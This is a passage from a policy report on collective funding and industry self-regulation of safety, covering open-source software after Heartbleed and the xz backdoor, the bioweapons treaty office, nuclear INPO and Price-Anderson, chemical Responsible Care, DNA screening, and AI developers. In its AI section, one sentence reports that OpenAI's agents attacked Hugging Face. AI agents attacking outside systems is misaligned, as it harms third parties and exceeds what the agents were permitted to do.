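Less than three weeks later, 13 large technology companies promised to pay $100,000 a year each for three years, about $3.9 million in total, into a fund for neglected software. The fund paid for full-time OpenSSL developers. Any of the 13 would have gained even by paying for this alone, so by Olson's test they were a privileged group, and their position before 2014 resembles a volunteer's dilemma. But it isn't clear that they were waiting for one another, because many companies had no idea how few people maintained the code they used. Bostrom's explanation, that people pay when they take a danger seriously, fits their speed once they found out better than free riding does, though free riding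 better explains why the fund was so small. Google also made its own version of OpenSSL to suit its products.

### The xz backdoor

The money raised after Heartbleed missed some programs that needed it, including xz, a set of tools for compressing files that is part of most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators now suspect were part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health. He gradually gave Jia Tan authority to publish new versions.

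In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let anyone with a secret key take control of a machine through the program used for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed in March that his logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to xz. The backdoored versions had reached test releases of several Linux systems but few of the stable releases that companies run. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

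Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, and he might have missed a more efficient one. His discovery fits Goeree, Holt and Smith's finding that large groups seldom end up with no volunteer, but he made it only because the code was public and he was curious enough to read it.

An attacker can pick the least protected part of a system, so security across thousands of programs is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose a company relies on 500 components, each with a 0.1 per cent chance a year that somebody subverts it. The chance that at least one is subverted in a year is about 39 per cent. If donors make the 100 most famous components perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 33 per cent. This is why a fund that rescued OpenSSL did so little for xz. A grant to Collin might not have been enough either, because he needed a trustworthy person to share the work, and the attacker volunteered for that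 role.

Governments and AI companies have since begun to pay. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, set up in 2022, put more than €20 million into about 60 projects in roughly its first two years. In the United States, the Python Software Foundation, which looks after one of the most popular programming languages, withdrew from a $1.5 million government grant in October 2025 over a condition about diversity programmes. Anthropic then promised it the same amount over two years. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others were giving $12.5 million for open-source security, about 0.3 per cent of what it would cost to write the software again.

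These companies have good private reasons to give, because they build their products on this software. They also add to the maintainers' work, because people now use AI to produce reports of supposed security flaws in bulk. Many of the reports are worthless, but a volunteer has to read each one to know which. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in early 2026 because they were getting so many worthless ones. AI can also find real flaws, but that helps only if somebody has time to fix them.

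### The biological weapons office

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or holding biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members and no inspectors. For three decades it had no permanent staff. In 2006 its members agreed to create an Implementation Support Unit, which started with three people in Geneva. The unit organises meetings, collects the declarations that members are supposed to make each year and helps them write national laws. In 2020 Toby Ord made a comparison much like Morrison's, between the convention's budget of $1.4 million a year and the larger budget of an average McDonald's restaurant. Members added one post to the unit in December 2022.

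The equivalent body for chemical weapons has about 500 staff and sends inspectors to factories and military sites. Shulman and Thornley's American programme would give the biological weapons unit $80 million a year, more than 50 times the budget Ord cited. If members split that sum as they split other United Nations costs, the American share would be under $20 million. That is far less than NASA spends on asteroids, so saving money can't be the main reason states have kept the unit so small.

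Some members do free ride in a small way by paying their dues late, and in 2018 the arrears led members to create a reserve fund to keep the unit and its meetings going. The larger obstacle is that members decide by consensus and disagree about what the unit is for. In the 1990s they negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. Many developing countries want more help with biotechnology, and some won't strengthen one part of the treaty without the others. Because any member can refuse, the group can do only what its least willing member accepts, as with the pledge that binds only if all ten companies sign.

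Members set up a working group in 2022 to try to break the deadlock. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists its seven topics, which include verification and the treaty's organisation. The group has to finish in December 2026. Its second-to-last session ended on 21 August with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the draft of its main report had reached a seventh revision by the following week. Even if the group agrees on a report, a conference of all members would still have to decide whether to act on it.

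States that want more done can fund it without the agreement of the rest. UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes how the unit has sought voluntary contributions to help African countries carry out the treaty. Canada is spending 4.5 million Canadian dollars over three years on similar work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* (2026). This avoids the veto but limits the work to tasks that a donor likes and the host country accepts, which rules out inspecting laboratories in a country that refuses.

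The treaty may still have done some good. CBW Events (2026) points out that biological weapons spread less over the past half-century than many people feared, and partly credits the treaty. Other explanations are possible, such as armies finding the weapons unreliable. Either way, a staff of three or four is unlikely to have made the difference.

### What brought the money

The three histories give different answers to whether money waits for a disaster.

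| Case | Who did the work | What changed the funding | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | A few observatories, with one full-time official in charge | Other plans at NASA that needed asteroids | A $1.6 billion telescope nearing completion, later funding in doubt |
| Open-source software | Volunteers and a few paid developers | Heartbleed, then xz, then AI companies' own needs | More grants, but many programs still depend on one or two people |
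| Biological weapons | A unit of three, later four | One extra post, agreed by consensus | Members still negotiating about inspections and structure |

Of the three cases, only open-source software fits the usual story, in which a visible failure brings in money within weeks. Near misses by asteroids and comet impacts on Jupiter helped to produce mandates from Congress, but the mandates came without a budget and achieved little for years. The search got money when it became useful to people who already had funding. The failures were clearest with biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining the treaty, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The American government responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on vaccines, drugs and research at home. The treaty got its three staff members five years after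 the letters. A disaster can therefore increase a country's spending on its own protection without increasing spending on protection shared between countries.

The cases also suggest that what more people could have achieved is a better measure of neglect than how few people were employed. A few telescopes were enough to find most of the kilometre-sized asteroids, because one catalogue serves everyone, and more observers with the same equipment would have added little. The neglected need was a telescope that could find smaller asteroids. A second trustworthy maintainer for xz might have prevented the affair. More staff at the biological weapons unit could help countries write better laws but couldn't make them accept inspections, so the unit's small size mostly results from disagreement over inspections.

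These cases don't show how often small groups fail or how often money comes too late, because the cases people remember are not typical. Heartbleed and xz are famous because something went wrong, while thousands of other programs with one tired maintainer have caused no trouble. Campaigners publicised the asteroid search and the biological weapons unit because they were so small, comparing each to a hamburger restaurant. Cases where institutions paid in good time are easier to forget. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have misread the date, and because little then went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Most of that money came from organisations repairing their own systems, so they kept most of the benefit. The three cases here lacked that advantage, as will most cases chosen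 because they were neglected.

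## Nuclear plants, chemicals and DNA synthesis: industries that organised their own safety

A company that prevents an accident at its plant, unlike one that fixes its own software, also protects the competitors that the public would have blamed along with it. Each company therefore has some reason to leave the expense to the others. Several industries have tried to stop their members from doing this, with very different results.

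### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse's owner had little to gain from explaining its mishaps to other companies.

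The accident released little radiation, but it threatened every company that owned a reactor, because a frightened public might not distinguish good operators from bad ones. Before the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, lists 27 members and attributes their support to the recognition that any one company's conduct affects them all. Rees (1994) describes the institute as a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of it.

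About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many of its members work at other plants, so they know where problems are easily missed. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the chief executives of all the companies hear the results at a private annual meeting. An executive with a bad rating has to face the other executives, whose own plants might close if his has an accident.

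A bad INPO rating also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures reactors against damage and lost output, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The mutual requires its customers to belong to INPO, and Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO keeps its reports from the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold its copies from a consumer group. Secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, but outsiders have to trust the industry's account of how well the reviews work.

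People disagree about how much INPO depends on the government. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the involvement of chief executives and the severity of the private reviews, not federal authority or costly penalties. But the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure has limits. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant earning nothing, the company's board listened when INPO told it that senior managers were to blame, and both the chairman and the president soon left.

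### Did the plants become safer?

According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s. Emergency shutdowns averaged about seven per reactor in 1980 and later became rare. Both figures are indirect evidence about meltdown risk, though a plant that seldom breaks down is probably also less likely to have a serious accident.

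It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, companies that sold power in competitive markets bought almost half the country's reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership raised plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent, so part of the improvement came from the profit motive.

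Improving a plant can increase the electricity it produces, so much of what INPO asks for is in the owner's own interest. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, INPO's Jeff Place says that costs fall as plants help one another improve. These benefits make INPO's work much easier than persuading companies to accept a pure loss for the public's sake.

INPO's reviewers also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years without INPO or the NRC noticing it.

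### The Price-Anderson Act

American reactor owners also insure one another. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe the public after an accident, because investors would not otherwise have built commercial reactors. In return, owners must accept liability for the harm and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a surcharge. Together, the layers provide at most about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor.

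The table applies these limits to accidents of three sizes.

| Harm to the public | Ordinary insurance | Each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (the Three Mile Island payments) | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $74 billion |

In a $10 billion accident, the company whose reactor failed pays the public the same $100 million as the other companies, or 1 per cent of the damage, although it also loses its reactor. If all reactors are equally risky, a company with one reactor is 94 times as likely to have to pay for another company's accident as for its own, so it has a reason to pay for inspections of other companies' plants.

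Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. That is doubtful, because in 1979 each reactor's share of the pool was at most $5 million, less than a large plant loses in a few weeks out of service. The companies had more to fear from the government closing all their plants, as Japan's did for a time after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The pool has become a stronger motive since Congress raised the payments.

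Critics call the limit a subsidy for nuclear power, since owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that harm to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims are assured of payment and receive it faster than through ordinary lawsuits. No accident has yet used up the first layer.

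The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident, which nobody can measure well. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $90 billion of harm, the $74 billion above the limit amounts to an average of $740,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average is $7.4 million, or about a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour that a large reactor produces. Repealing the limit would not make owners pay all of this, because many could not pay anything close to $90 billion. The Act may raise more for victims than unlimited liability would, since it also collects money from companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

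New kinds of reactor could weaken the arrangement. INPO has gained its first member from this part of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). But reactors below 100 megawatts don't belong to the shared pool, and their total liability is capped at $560 million. Unless Congress changes the law, their owners have less reason to watch one another.

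### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed all American chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a new programme, Responsible Care, compulsory for its members.

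Members had to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering subjects from pollution to emergency planning. But each company set its own targets. One rule required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but specified no amount, so a company could meet it by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves once a year and sent the results to the association. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for poor compliance.

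King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with companies that had never joined. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

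The method had three steps:

1. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how poisonous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each one by how far it was above or below that amount.
3. They averaged each company's scores and measured how much they changed from one year to the next, allowing for size, public visibility and how dirty the company was at the start.

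Members polluted more than similar non-members, and from 1990 onwards they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while other companies began to improve faster.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little statistical power. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

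Membership could still help a careless company. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a polluter benefits from the others' good reputation, and after an accident it can argue that it followed accepted practice. King and Michael Barnett later found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices less once Responsible Care existed. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution faster.

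Membership may have had a different effect on accidents. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it considerably reduced the number of accidents at American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and kill its workers, while toxic releases mostly harm people living nearby. If both studies are right, companies used what they learned from one another when it saved them money, and did little extra to protect outsiders.

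The association later added the checks that were missing. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry official replied to new criticism from Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, called compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with contributing directly to the reforms. Their results describe the first version of Responsible Care, so they can't show how well the audited version works.

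### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA by post from companies that make it. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Since 2009, many of the largest suppliers have belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol.

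DNA synthesis companies pay for screening themselves. Software can check most orders cheaply, but an expert has to review the ones it flags while the customer waits. Suppose an order sells for $100 and costs $89 to make and $3 to screen, leaving a profit of $8. A rival that doesn't screen can charge $98 and earn $9. Honest customers have little reason to pay the extra $2, because screening protects the public as a whole, and they share in that protection whichever supplier they choose.

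Non-members can also defeat the purpose of the scheme. Even if suppliers that screen make 80 per cent of all custom DNA, a person with bad intentions needs only one that doesn't. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes this point about American rules, since about 34 per cent of the world's providers are in China. Screening is therefore close to a weakest-link good, though even an incomplete scheme stops people who are careless or don't know which suppliers are lax.

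The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told scientists with federal research grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order of May 2025 withdrew that framework and promised a replacement within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main terms:

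- Scientists with federal life-science grants must buy DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the suppliers by trying to get past their checks.
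- Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its penalties reverse the incentive in the $100 example, because a scientist who saves $2 by using a supplier that doesn't screen orders risks losing a grant. But the government can penalise only those it funds. Private laboratories and companies can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening.

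The biologist Kevin Esvelt told *Science* that the new US policy on synthetic DNA would make DNA harder to misuse, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Inspection is itself a public good, so requiring it without funding it could leave the checks incomplete.

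In June 2026 the heads of leading DNA companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Such a law would stop companies that already screen from losing customers to those that don't. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter. Their support costs them less than it seems, because DNA suppliers would pay for the screening. AI companies would also benefit from a barrier between their models' advice and an actual weapon.

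Bills in both houses of Congress would cover private buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence suppliers abroad, since those that want American customers would have to comply. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A large supplier can spread the cost of screening software over millions of orders, and might welcome a standard that a small competitor can't afford.

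### What made the difference

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO, drawing on Rees's work. INPO had fewer companies to monitor, and electricity regulation had reduced competition between them. It also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC its findings on a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry body usually can't impose such a penalty by itself, partly because competition law limits how companies may punish one another.

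The table adds DNA suppliers and AI developers to the comparison.

| | Nuclear plants | Chemical makers in the 1990s | DNA suppliers before the 2026 policy | Leading AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one accident hurt all of them? | Yes, through shared payments and possible closures | Partly, through reputation | Partly, through regulation | Partly, through regulation and public opinion |
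| How many companies? | 27 INPO members and no outsiders | About 1,500, of which 160 or fewer were members | Many, in several countries | A handful, with others close behind |
| Can anyone check on them? | Yes, other plants and the regulator | Releases, but not management practices | Only with test orders or an audit | Seldom |
| What happens to a careless one? | The regulator can close it | Almost nothing | Some scientists avoid it | Little so far |

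The chemical industry shows that visibility alone isn't enough. Anyone could look up a factory's toxic releases, but the association didn't penalise factories for them. In the laboratory experiments, too, players kept contributing when they could both see and punish free riders. Competition seems less decisive than King and Lenox's comparison suggests, since INPO kept working after many plants began to compete in the late 1990s. Because the nuclear industry had every advantage, we can't tell from its success which one mattered most.

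### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI companies are few enough to organise. In September 2026 six of them, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump that supports outside auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats. That is fewer than INPO's 27 members. But running a reactor in the United States requires a licence, whereas an AI developer can stay out of any such group and keep operating. Chinese companies and the makers of open-weight models could also undo some of the members' work, as a lax DNA supplier can undo the work of more careful ones.

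AI companies only partly share the consequences of one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the government turned its attention to the whole industry. But a business that loses faith in one AI company can move to another, which households in 1979 could not do with nuclear plants, so a rival's accident may also bring in customers. The AI companies also have no common fund that would make each pay for the others' accidents, though Trout's proposed insurance pool would create one.

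Compliance is much harder to see at an AI company than at a power station. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but those evaluators have no agreed standard to apply. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Inspectors can't pass on the lessons of a near miss they haven't heard about, as at Three Mile Island.

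Penalties are the weakest part. The accord isn't legally binding, and no regulator backs the Frontier Model Forum. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the White House task force on AI told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A month later, its members were instead discussing protection from legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report. CNA mentions such protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

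Leniency in exchange for honesty can work, and INPO's secrecy is part of a similar bargain. But the NRC independently inspects the same plants and can close them, whereas AI companies would get the leniency without an equivalent inspector.

Jay Clayton, the head of the White House AI task force, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a body of this kind for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI version with the same powers would be much closer to INPO than to early Responsible Care. It would still have no authority over developers abroad, and its founding members could write standards that they already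 meet and newcomers can't afford.
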